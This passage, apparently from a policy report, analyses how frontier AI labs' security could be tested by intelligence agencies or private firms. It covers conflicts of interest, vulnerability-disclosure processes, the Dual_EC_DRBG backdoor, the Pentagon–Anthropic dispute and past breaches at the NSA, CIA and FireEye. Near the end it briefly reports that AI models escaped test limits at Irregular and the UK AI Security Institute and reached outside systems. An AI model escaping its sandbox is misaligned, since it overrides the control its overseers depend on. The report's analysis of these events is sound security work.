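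A contractor applies, confirms that it qualifies and agrees to the terms. The NSA can then look for weaknesses in the contractor's internet-facing systems, help block connections to known malicious sites and share intelligence about attackers. Mitch and colleagues add that the NSA performs penetration tests to guide repairs. The contractor gets the findings and fixes the problems.

The arrangement solves several practical problems because the government pays, the company gives permission in advance, and both sides know which systems the NSA may access. A lab with a Pentagon contract may already qualify, but the government would need to widen the eligibility rules for other labs to join.

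The tests would need more change. There are tens of thousands of defence contractors, and many are small firms that need basic protection. A frontier lab can buy scans of its internet-facing systems from a commercial company, so it would gain more from a long attack by a government red team. The template is therefore more useful for its agreements than for its tests.

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a purple-team exercise. For example, government attackers could copy a marker file while the defenders watch which alerts appear, then repeat the theft after the defenders change their settings. The lab would learn a lot at little risk, but outsiders would learn less because defenders who know about an attack are likely to perform better than they would against a real intruder.

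### Government's role in RAND's study and the SL5 draft

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They set out four ways to govern labs' security but did not recommend any single one for every situation.

| Approach | Who takes part | Who tests | Security the study expects |
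|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and red teams | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Approved outside assessors | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Outside auditors | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that ask for help | Their own testers, with some government help | Low |

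The first approach is the closest to Nevo's. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's centre into a regulator and divide models into three tiers by the computing power used to train them. In the study's example, makers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would face regular audits and government penetration tests. Red teams from the NSA or CISA could carry out the tests and report to the regulator. A lab might have 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, whereas Nevo's proposal sets no deadlines. If the lab did not act, the regulator could fine it, restrict its work or name it publicly.

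Even this regime would not require labs to protect against every state. Its standards aim at roughly SL3 and SL4, so a lab could comply fully and still be vulnerable to an OC5 attacker. The government could run harder tests, but it would have no clear basis in the standards for punishing a lab that failed one.

Federal agencies can already use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that a developer can offer a model this way without applying the same controls to its own development systems. An assessor could therefore examine the cloud service without looking at the network where the lab trained the model. A new authorisation scheme would need to cover both.

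The study and Nevo's proposal are not fully independent, because Nevo gave the study's team strategic direction and led RAND's earlier work on model weights. Their overlap on government red teams is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than it might seem.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft SL5 standard, gives government more of a supporting role. Thiergart and colleagues mainly want private companies to build the protections, but they identify places where companies may need the state's help. Vetting is the clearest example. They suggest labs might get help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law.

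In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) similarly expects that companies may need advice and support from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of security. A government could provide such help without judging the result. For example, it could vet a lab's staff while a private assessor tests the lab's network.

Another difficulty is that the task force wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to do so, and an exercise like CISA's would take eight. Labs and agencies would have to agree on the tests and test the main components well before anyone made the decision.

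### The case against compulsory testing

Supporters of compulsory tests argue that a voluntary programme may miss the labs that need it most. A company that suspects its defences are poor has a reason to decline, and testing other labs well would not protect that company's model weights.

Opponents can reply that government tests carry risks. Mitch and colleagues expect labs to worry about exposing intellectual property and private data, disrupting their work and attracting more official scrutiny. The worry about scrutiny has some basis. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities. NSPM-11 also provides for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A lab could reasonably fear that an agency would use a bad test result as leverage in another dispute.

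A legal duty might also make labs less candid. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies which feel no ownership of the rules may do only the minimum. A lab could give testers every document the law requires but not mention an old server that worries its engineers. A lab that volunteered for testing would have more reason to mention it, since it asked for the help. Compulsory rules can also be harder for small companies, which may not have large security teams.

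American law already requires mock attacks on nuclear power plants. At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs an exercise at each plant in which a trained team tries to get past the guards. But this is a limited precedent for AI labs, because the commission's rules do not require plants to protect themselves against attacks by a foreign government. If Congress required an AI lab to withstand OC5, it would be asking much more of the lab, and the lab could fairly ask what the state would do in return.

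The Constitution also imposes limits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. A law on testing labs would need a similar procedure, or it could make testing a condition of something the labs want. Belfield suggests that governments could allow only developers that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. That would give labs a strong incentive to accept testing, but blocking a lab from accumulating chips would be a severe penalty for a dispute over the scope of a test.

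The strongest practical objection is that there are too few experienced testers, and a law could not fix that by the time it took effect. If CISA had to test every large lab each year with too few staff, it would probably run shorter and easier exercises, and the official results would make labs seem more secure than they are.

These objections are stronger against forcing labs to accept government attackers than against forcing them to undergo tests. A law modelled on Europe's rules for banks could require each large lab to hire an approved firm, give it realistic leg-ups and let a regulator check the scope. Such tests would not show whether a lab could keep out OC5, but a poorly defended lab could no longer avoid being tested. Government operators could then concentrate on the few labs that claim SL4 or SL5 and are willing to let an intelligence agency in.

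## Conflicts of interest when an intelligence agency is the assessor

An intelligence agency that tests a frontier lab learns the lab's weaknesses and has other uses for that knowledge. It breaks into foreign networks that run some of the same software, and it may want the lab's models for its own work. It also belongs to a government that can cancel the lab's contracts. The agency could still report accurately, but outsiders cannot check a classified test, so they have to consider what the agency stood to gain or lose from the result.

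### Flaws that an agency would rather keep

Suppose an NSA team finds an unknown flaw in a lab's firewall. If the agency tells the firewall's maker, a patch will protect the lab and every other customer. If it keeps the flaw secret, its operators can use it against foreign targets that have the same firewall. This choice is called an equities decision, and the United States and Britain have both published how they make it.

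The charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in November 2017, contains the American rules. An agency that discovers a flaw sends it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If they disagree, their specialists get seven business days to find a compromise. If they can't, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the White House. The maker should hear about the flaw within seven business days of a decision to disclose it, where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

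Britain's process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which GCHQ published in 2018, stays mostly inside GCHQ. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. If they don't agree to disclose it, the case goes to a board, usually chaired by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm. The NCSC's chief executive oversees the process and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary.

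| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Disclose, unless there is an overriding reason not to | Disclose, unless there is an overriding reason not to |
| Main exceptions | Flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners; badly configured devices | Flaws that a partner country has already reviewed; products that are unsupported or insecure by design |
| Outside check | Annual reports to Congress | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge |
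| Published figures | 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, ten of them first considered in earlier years | No regular total appears to be public |

The American exception for private agreements could matter when an agency tests a lab. Dark Reading quotes Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who worried that non-disclosure agreements would let flaws bypass the process, because such agreements are reportedly very common. A lab's contract with its testers would normally include a confidentiality clause. Unless the lab words it carefully, the agency could argue that the clause bars it from telling the firewall's maker about a flaw.

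A president could also rewrite the process without Congress. "This is policy not law," another critic said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

The published figures don't show how often agencies keep flaws secret. The American total for 2023 omits the number kept. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the undisclosed flaws could have included the most valuable ones. The agency also did not say whether its operators had used the disclosed flaws before reporting them.

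The NSA can reply that it does disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit for reporting it. Keeping a flaw secret may also do little harm if nobody else finds it. RAND researchers who studied about 200 zero-days estimated in 2017 that outsiders would publicly disclose only about 5.7 per cent of a secret stock within a year. But they made that estimate before AI models could find thousands of serious flaws. If a rival service can now rediscover a flaw much sooner, the case for leaving the lab's firewall unpatched is weaker.

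The conflict is also limited to software that the agency's foreign targets use. The NSA would have little reason not to report a forgotten copy of an American lab's weights, since that weakness would not help it spy on a ministry in Beijing.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-known reason to distrust the NSA's security advice is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US standards institute, NIST, published it in 2006 with the NSA's help. In 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a backdoor for predicting its output.

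The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical. At each step the generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as the next secret number. Ordinary observers see the output but can't work out s.

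Now suppose the designer picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can recover sQ from the output, after trying at most about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out. Multiplying by d gives:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The eavesdropper may then be able to decrypt messages that rely on that output.

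In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard. That month NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it later withdrew it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly adding a backdoor. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA has the secret number needed to predict the generator's output, but the mathematics, the leaked documents and the reported payment make it hard to explain the design as an accident.

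The network-equipment maker Juniper used the same method with its own value of Q. In 2015 it found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. Even if an agency weakens a product only for its own use, another state may be able to take over the weakness.

The NSA's defenders can point to a better outcome from the 1970s, when the agency helped IBM strengthen the Data Encryption Standard against an attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. But the standard's key was short enough for an agency with powerful computers to guess. A lab could therefore get both excellent and self-serving advice from the NSA in the same document, so it should have outside experts check any design its own staff cannot explain.

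### The agency as a customer

Intelligence agencies also want to use the models they might help to protect. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for "access to all the models." DiMolfetta points out that the agency could use a company's service, run a copy on government machines, or receive a model to test classified networks.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. According to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), which summarises that newspaper's reporting from unnamed sources, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA in June. DiMolfetta cites later reports that the agency was trying the model on the defences of American military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

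An agency that is also the lab's customer may be too lenient. If the NSA's operators rely on a model, a report that the lab is insecure could interrupt their access, perhaps by strengthening calls to suspend the model. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute, so officials know how that would affect their work. The agency may also be too harsh, and use a poor result to bargain for a lower price or fewer restrictions on use.

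The best reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that customers have good reason to test their suppliers. If China stole the weights of a model that the NSA used, it could study the model for weaknesses and use them against American networks. An NSA team would therefore want to find the lab's security flaws. This argument is persuasive for the private report that the lab receives, but less so for a public verdict, because the agency could want the flaws fixed and still prefer that nobody outside hear about them.

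A successful test might also give the agency access it would otherwise have to negotiate for. If testers copy the real weights, the NSA can run the model without the lab's restrictions. The lab can avoid this by having testers steal a harmless marker file instead, but the testers may still learn the model's architecture or training methods along the way.

### The power to punish

A government that assesses a lab can also punish it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use a security label as leverage, although that dispute began in contract talks rather than a security test.

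Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use a different law to force it to supply its models. The company refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

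The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department had identified no supply-chain risk from it before March. A lab could therefore pass a demanding government review and still receive a damaging security label a few months later.

Two courts have since disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and that the government had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one.

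The appeals court's majority gives the Pentagon its best defence. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and the department feared that it might add more that would block military work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues similarly that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

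The second designation remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis critical of the ruling, warns that federal contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products and stop using them in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon announced its conclusion before doing the required analysis (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing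 because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A red-team report would make such a designation much harder to challenge. Lin could dismiss the government's evidence partly because there was so little of it. If the Pentagon had held a classified report listing thirty real weaknesses in the lab's network, a judge might have deferred to the department even if its motive was the same. Every lab has weaknesses, so an agency that tested every lab would have evidence to use against any that fell out of favour.

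Another penalty comes from NSPM-11, in which the White House wants agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially change a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A lab might keep a remote shut-off to stop an intruder from using a hijacked copy. Testers could report the shut-off as a sensible defence, while another office in the same government treated it as grounds for ending the contract.

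Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for test arrangements and sharing threat intelligence. The NSA could therefore keep testing a lab that had lost its other government work, although the lab would have little reason to cooperate.

### Setting the threshold and deciding who meets it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps set the classified threshold for models' hacking ability and decides which models reach it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch a mistake.

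A developer can't avoid the NSA's judgement by staying out of the voluntary programme. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA only has to tell developers about its assessments "as appropriate". Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where outsiders can review decisions through some combination of published criteria, public comment and records.

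The NSA has a reasonable case for secrecy. If a test of hacking skill were published, attackers might learn which techniques work, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The director must also consult other officials, and the label alone leads only to a request for early access.

Combining the two roles would be more harmful in tests of labs' defences. Suppose the NSA recommended an encryption product, made it part of the standard and then tested labs against that standard. If the product had a flaw, the agency's testers might miss it because they shared the designers' assumptions. If the flaw was deliberate, as it appears to have been in Dual_EC_DRBG, the testers would have orders not to report it.

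### Whether FFRDCs would be independent

Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate government-sponsored research centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. Agencies would still make the final decisions, as they do for government cloud services. She argues that the centres have secure buildings and relevant experience, and that they don't need AI companies' money because their agreements restrict outside work. Her proposal concerns tests of models, but a government could use the same arrangement for test attacks on labs' networks.

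Federal procurement rules support part of her case. They require an FFRDC to act in the public interest, with objectivity and independence, and to avoid organisational conflicts of interest. They also bar it from competing with private firms for ordinary federal work. An FFRDC that found a serious security flaw at OpenAI would therefore risk much less by reporting it than a firm hoping to be rehired.

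The centres are less independent of the government. The same rules require them to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsor, which reviews each agreement at least every five years and can decline to renew it. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres that Liu suggests. The NSA is the main sponsor of one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre could hardly be an independent check on the NSA's judgement of a lab.

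The other three are the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and a centre run by MITRE, a non-profit company. They don't depend on the NSA in the same way. But each depends on the department that blacklisted Anthropic, so all three might hesitate to publish a finding that Anthropic's defences were better than a rival's.

A civilian sponsor would reduce this problem. NIST already sponsors an FFRDC for cybersecurity, which MITRE also runs. That centre's managers would answer to the Commerce Department, though MITRE as a company would still want defence contracts. Congress could also pay for the tests directly, fix the length of the agreement and give the centre the right to publish its verdict without the sponsor's approval. An FFRDC with those protections would be more independent than either the NSA or a firm that the lab pays. But it would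 still need the NSA's intelligence to imitate an OC5 attacker, and the NSA could refuse to share it.

### Another country's spy agency

Foreign customers have a separate reason to doubt such tests. A German company that sends confidential documents to an American model can't tell whether an NSA team that tested the lab kept a way to get back into its systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers outside the United States may face similar objections at home if they submit models to an American signals-intelligence agency.

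The American government can already demand some foreign users' data from American companies through surveillance orders, so an American official could argue that a security test would add little. Those orders are themselves a reason for foreign distrust. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transatlantic data transfers, largely because of American surveillance law. Unlike an order for one customer's messages, a test would also show the agency how the lab's internal systems work.

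Countries have separated defence from espionage to different degrees. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its staff can draw on intelligence about foreign hackers, but they share a director with people whose spying depends on unpatched software. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the foreign intelligence service's code department and became a separate agency in 1991. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, created in 2009, has no espionage mission and sits under an office that reports to the prime minister.

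In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended a similar split in the United States, which would have moved the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive branches in 2016, then set up a cybersecurity directorate within the agency in 2019.

Agencies that are separate from the intelligence services still have links to them. Germany's BSI answers to the interior ministry, which also oversees the domestic intelligence service. In 2015, the news site Netzpolitik published documents showing that the BSI had helped develop police spyware. French agencies share information about major attacks. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which is not part of GCHQ. A lab that gives a civilian body access should therefore ask who else can use that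 access.

An assessor outside an intelligence agency may not be free to publish either. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that CAISI, a civilian centre in the Commerce Department, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

A civilian agency such as ANSSI or the BSI would probably be easier for foreign users to trust than the NSA or GCHQ. But it would still serve one government, and it may have less experience attacking networks. An American lab might also reasonably fear that European officials would pass its research to a European competitor.

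### Safeguards

Compulsory disclosure is the most direct remedy for the equities problem. The agency would have to tell the lab about every route it found, and tell the maker of the affected product about every previously unknown flaw, because the lab can't patch another company's firewall software. An agency under this rule would probably not use its best zero-days in the test, but the referee could simulate one. The test would lose some realism, but the agency would have less to hide.

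The lab can check part of the agency's account against its own records. Before the test begins, it could start sending a copy of all its logs to an outside custodian, so that neither side can alter them later. Those logs would show most of what the testers did inside the network, though not anything they noticed but didn't use.

Limits on reuse are harder to enforce. A contract could forbid the agency to use passwords, code or network plans obtained in the test for espionage, purchasing decisions or penalties. Agencies will sometimes accept such terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that officials were finalising a classified contract for the NSA to use Anthropic's products, with a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data. But the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its models.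 A lab would have the same problem enforcing a tester's promises.

After a test, the lab can partly protect itself by changing every password, rebuilding the machines that testers touched and looking for new accounts. It can't erase what the testers remember, so the agency should keep them out of operations against AI companies and out of contract talks with the lab for a few years.

Labs could be protected from punishment in much the way American pilots are. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own safety mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally can't use these reports to penalise them, unless the reports involve accidents or crimes. Congress could similarly bar agencies from using a lab's test results in contract decisions, except in cases of deliberate concealment. Without a law, a later administration could drop this protection as easily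 as it could rewrite the equities process.

Outside observers could check whether the agency followed these rules, but they would need security clearances, jobs that the agency doesn't control, and full access to the operators' notes. The British commissioner's oversight of equities decisions shows that a senior judge can review such secrets. American oversight bodies can be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. An observer appointed by Congress for a fixed term would be safer, though a foreign customer might also want one from its own country.

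### Compared with a firm that the lab pays

| Possible conflict | Intelligence agency | Firm that the lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping software flaws | Could use them in foreign operations | Has little use for them, unless it also sells exploits |
| Pleasing the lab | May want continued access to models | Wants the next contract |
| Punishing the lab | Government can cancel contracts or apply a security label | Can damage the lab's reputation, at a cost to its own business |
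| Remedy if it breaks the rules | Lawsuit that state secrecy may obstruct | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breach of contract |

A paid firm's conflict of interest is easier to reduce than the NSA's, because the NSA would still want foreign intelligence no matter who paid it. A regulator could choose the firm and pay it from a levy on all the labs, so that no single lab could reward it for a lenient report.

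An agency's skill may still make up for its conflicts, depending on how often they change the verdict. In the earlier invented example, 900 of 1,000 labs are vulnerable to an OC5 attacker, and a strong tester breaks into 95 per cent of those 900. If the tester reports every success, about 31 per cent of the labs with clean results are vulnerable. If it hides one success in five, perhaps to protect a zero-day, it reports clean results for 171 of the 855 labs it broke into, as well as for the 45 vulnerable labs it missed and the 100 sound ones. About 68 per cent of the labs with clean results would then be vulnerable.

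A completely candid firm could match that if it broke into 76 per cent of the vulnerable labs, since 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Commercial firms probably fall well short of that rate against OC5, so a somewhat biased agency could still provide better evidence. The firm would be the better choice for a lab whose weaknesses an ordinary team can find.

A lab could also use both an intelligence agency and a private firm in one exercise, with the agency's operators attacking while the firm keeps an independent record. The firm would have little reason to protect the agency's zero-days, and the agency would lose no fee by contradicting a flattering account of the lab. But the firm's staff would see how the agency works, so the agency would probably bring only tools it was willing to expose.

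## Whether past breaches disqualify an assessor

Even an honest assessor may have its findings about a lab stolen. Thieves or insiders have taken secrets from the NSA, the CIA and private companies that do similar work. Critics cite these breaches to argue that such organisations are not competent to judge a lab's defences, or that no lab should let them keep records of its weaknesses. The evidence supports the concern about keeping records much better than the concern about competence.

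### The NSA's losses

Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA systems in Hawaii, copied classified files and gave some of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later put the total he copied at about 1.5 million documents, but nobody has established how many he passed on. His job gave him wide access, so he had little need to hack anything.

The NSA then planned 40 measures to better protect its networks. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general examined seven of them and found that the agency had not effectively carried out three. One was a plan to reduce the number of people with privileged access, which Snowden had used.

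In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), investigators' leading theory at the time was that an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, and Russian hackers had found them. Reuters' sources said that person had admitted the mistake soon afterwards.

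The NSA did not warn companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, whose products the tools could break into. It adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools. The sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, so the agency did not feel obliged to warn the companies immediately. This equities decision let the NSA keep using the tools. The companies issued patches only after the Shadow Brokers published the tools.

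Investigators may have been wrong about the remote computer. Sophos (2017), a security company, cited a New York Times report that after 15 months the NSA and the FBI still could not tell whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both. The case remained unsolved in May 2026, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026), an article about the group.

The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which exploited flaws in Windows and let an intruder spread quickly between computers on the same network. North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, and Russian hackers built it into NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide. The security researcher Schneier pointed out in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) that the NSA did warn Microsoft this time, months before the Shadow Brokers released the tool. Microsoft had a patch ready before the release, so the victims were largely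 organisations that had not installed it.

### The CIA's Vault 7 leak

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. That October, the agency's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) explained the loss. The Justice Department later released an excerpt in court filings and gave it to Senator Wyden's office. Wyden sent it to the director of national intelligence with a letter about weak security at the intelligence agencies.

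The task force concluded that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the network where the agency developed its tools did not monitor what users did. Users shared administrators' passwords and could read old data indefinitely. The network also lacked effective controls on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments.

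The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known. The unit that built the tools had also failed to prepare "mitigation packages" to limit the damage if somebody exposed the tools.

The investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, which suggests that dividing a network into compartments helps, but it was also several terabytes and so harder to copy.

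A court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, to 40 years in prison for the theft and for possessing child sexual abuse images. The judge said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024).

### What Mythos found in classified systems

A more recent claim concerns classified networks, where an agency would probably keep a lab's test results. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

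*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026), published 12 days later, gives the fullest account of what happened. An unnamed US official told the AP that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the systems together. They did so through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. Mythos identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that it could not necessarily exploit them in that time.

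The official therefore confirmed much less than Warner had claimed. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody has claimed an outsider broke in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters said in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* that it could not immediately verify the story.

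Neither Warner nor the official said which systems the model examined, or whether it broke into any of them in a way that would have given a spy useful access. It is also unclear whether the model started with a login or source code, and whether security staff were trying to stop it. Warner's sentence is therefore poor evidence that an outsider could break into most American classified networks in hours. The official's account is still a good reason for a lab not to assume that its findings would be safe on a classified network.

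### Breaches at private assessors

Private companies have suffered comparable losses. In December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that state hackers had stolen the tools its red teams used to test clients. None of the tools contained a zero-day, and FireEye immediately published more than 300 countermeasures for detecting or blocking them. The hackers had also looked for information about government customers, though FireEye had seen no evidence that they took data from its main systems for client work.

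FireEye's investigation exposed a much larger operation. The hackers had got in through a tampered update to network-management software from SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the hackers used it to enter several US government departments undetected. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Peter Williams, who sold trade secrets to the Russian broker Operation Zero, ran Trenchant, an L3Harris unit that develops hacking tools for the American government and its allies. According to prosecutors, he took at least eight exploit components over about three years and cost the company $35 million. When Trenchant learned that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. A lab should therefore ask an assessor to say who would investigate the assessor's own most senior staff.

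In 2026, AI models escaped the limits of tests that Irregular ran and reached the systems of outside companies. A similar escape happened at the UK AI Security Institute that year. Irregular's case bears on whether it can control automated attacks on a lab's live network, but it is weak evidence of how safely the firm stores its reports, because it didn't involve a thief seeking a client's secrets.

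### Attacking well and defending badly

Attack and defence are different skills, so the loss of EternalBlue gives a lab some reason to doubt the responsible agency's security advice but doesn't show that the agency is a poor attacker. Attackers need to find only one route that works, while defenders have to maintain thousands of accounts and machines, usually under pressure from colleagues who want to work faster.

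The CIA's unit illustrates the difference. The task force found that it had concentrated on building cyber weapons "at the expense of securing their own systems". Its engineers could break into phones, but they shared administrators' passwords with each other. If they had stolen the marker file from a lab, their own poor security would not have made that result any less convincing.

FireEye's case also weakens the objection. State hackers got into the company, but it detected them and uncovered an operation that government departments had missed. A lab that rejected FireEye because of the breach might have hired a competitor that had looked less carefully for intruders. An assessor with no known breaches may have excellent security, or it may have been breached without knowing it, as the CIA was before WikiLeaks published its stolen files.

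The objection is stronger against audits and advice. The CIA's development network was officially certified and met all the agency's requirements at the time of the theft. An assessor who audited a lab against those requirements could approve a network with shared passwords and no user monitoring. Labs should therefore be more sceptical of a breached agency's checklist than of its red team, and should ask someone with a good defensive record to review the fixes that the red team recommends.

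Government networks also have problems with routine maintenance. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the NSA's internal classified network went offline in November 2026. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the cause was urgent patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The NSA called it a temporary problem during routine maintenance and said its critical functions had kept running. An outage isn't a breach, and installing urgent patches quickly is good practice. But the episode suggests that an agency with old systems may underestimate how hard repairs will be for a lab, or may understand the difficulty especially well.

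Repeated failures are more informative than a single one. The CIA task force acknowledged that, after breaches elsewhere in government, the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed. The NSA had still not finished its repairs three years after the Snowden leaks. A lab can reasonably ask an assessor what it changed after its last breach and who outside the organisation checked the changes. If an agency refuses to answer, the lab has a reason to limit what the agency may take away, even if the agency's hackers are the best available.

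### Why stored findings are the bigger danger

A full test report lists the routes that worked, the accounts that gave the most access and the places nobody was monitoring. A foreign intelligence service that stole it could skip months of reconnaissance and go directly to the weakest point. The danger is greater when the testers are good, because a better team would write a report more useful to the thief.

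It also grows with the number of labs an assessor tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each keep only their own report, and a capable attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of stealing each one. The assessor then puts copies of all five in a central store, which the attacker also has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking into each year. The chance that the attacker gets a particular lab's report in a given year rises from 10 to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). The chance that the attacker gets all five in the same year rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10.

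Better security at the assessor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the central store were ten times safer than a lab, the chance of losing a particular report would be 10.9 per cent, only slightly higher than without the store. But the chance of losing all five would still be about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than without it.

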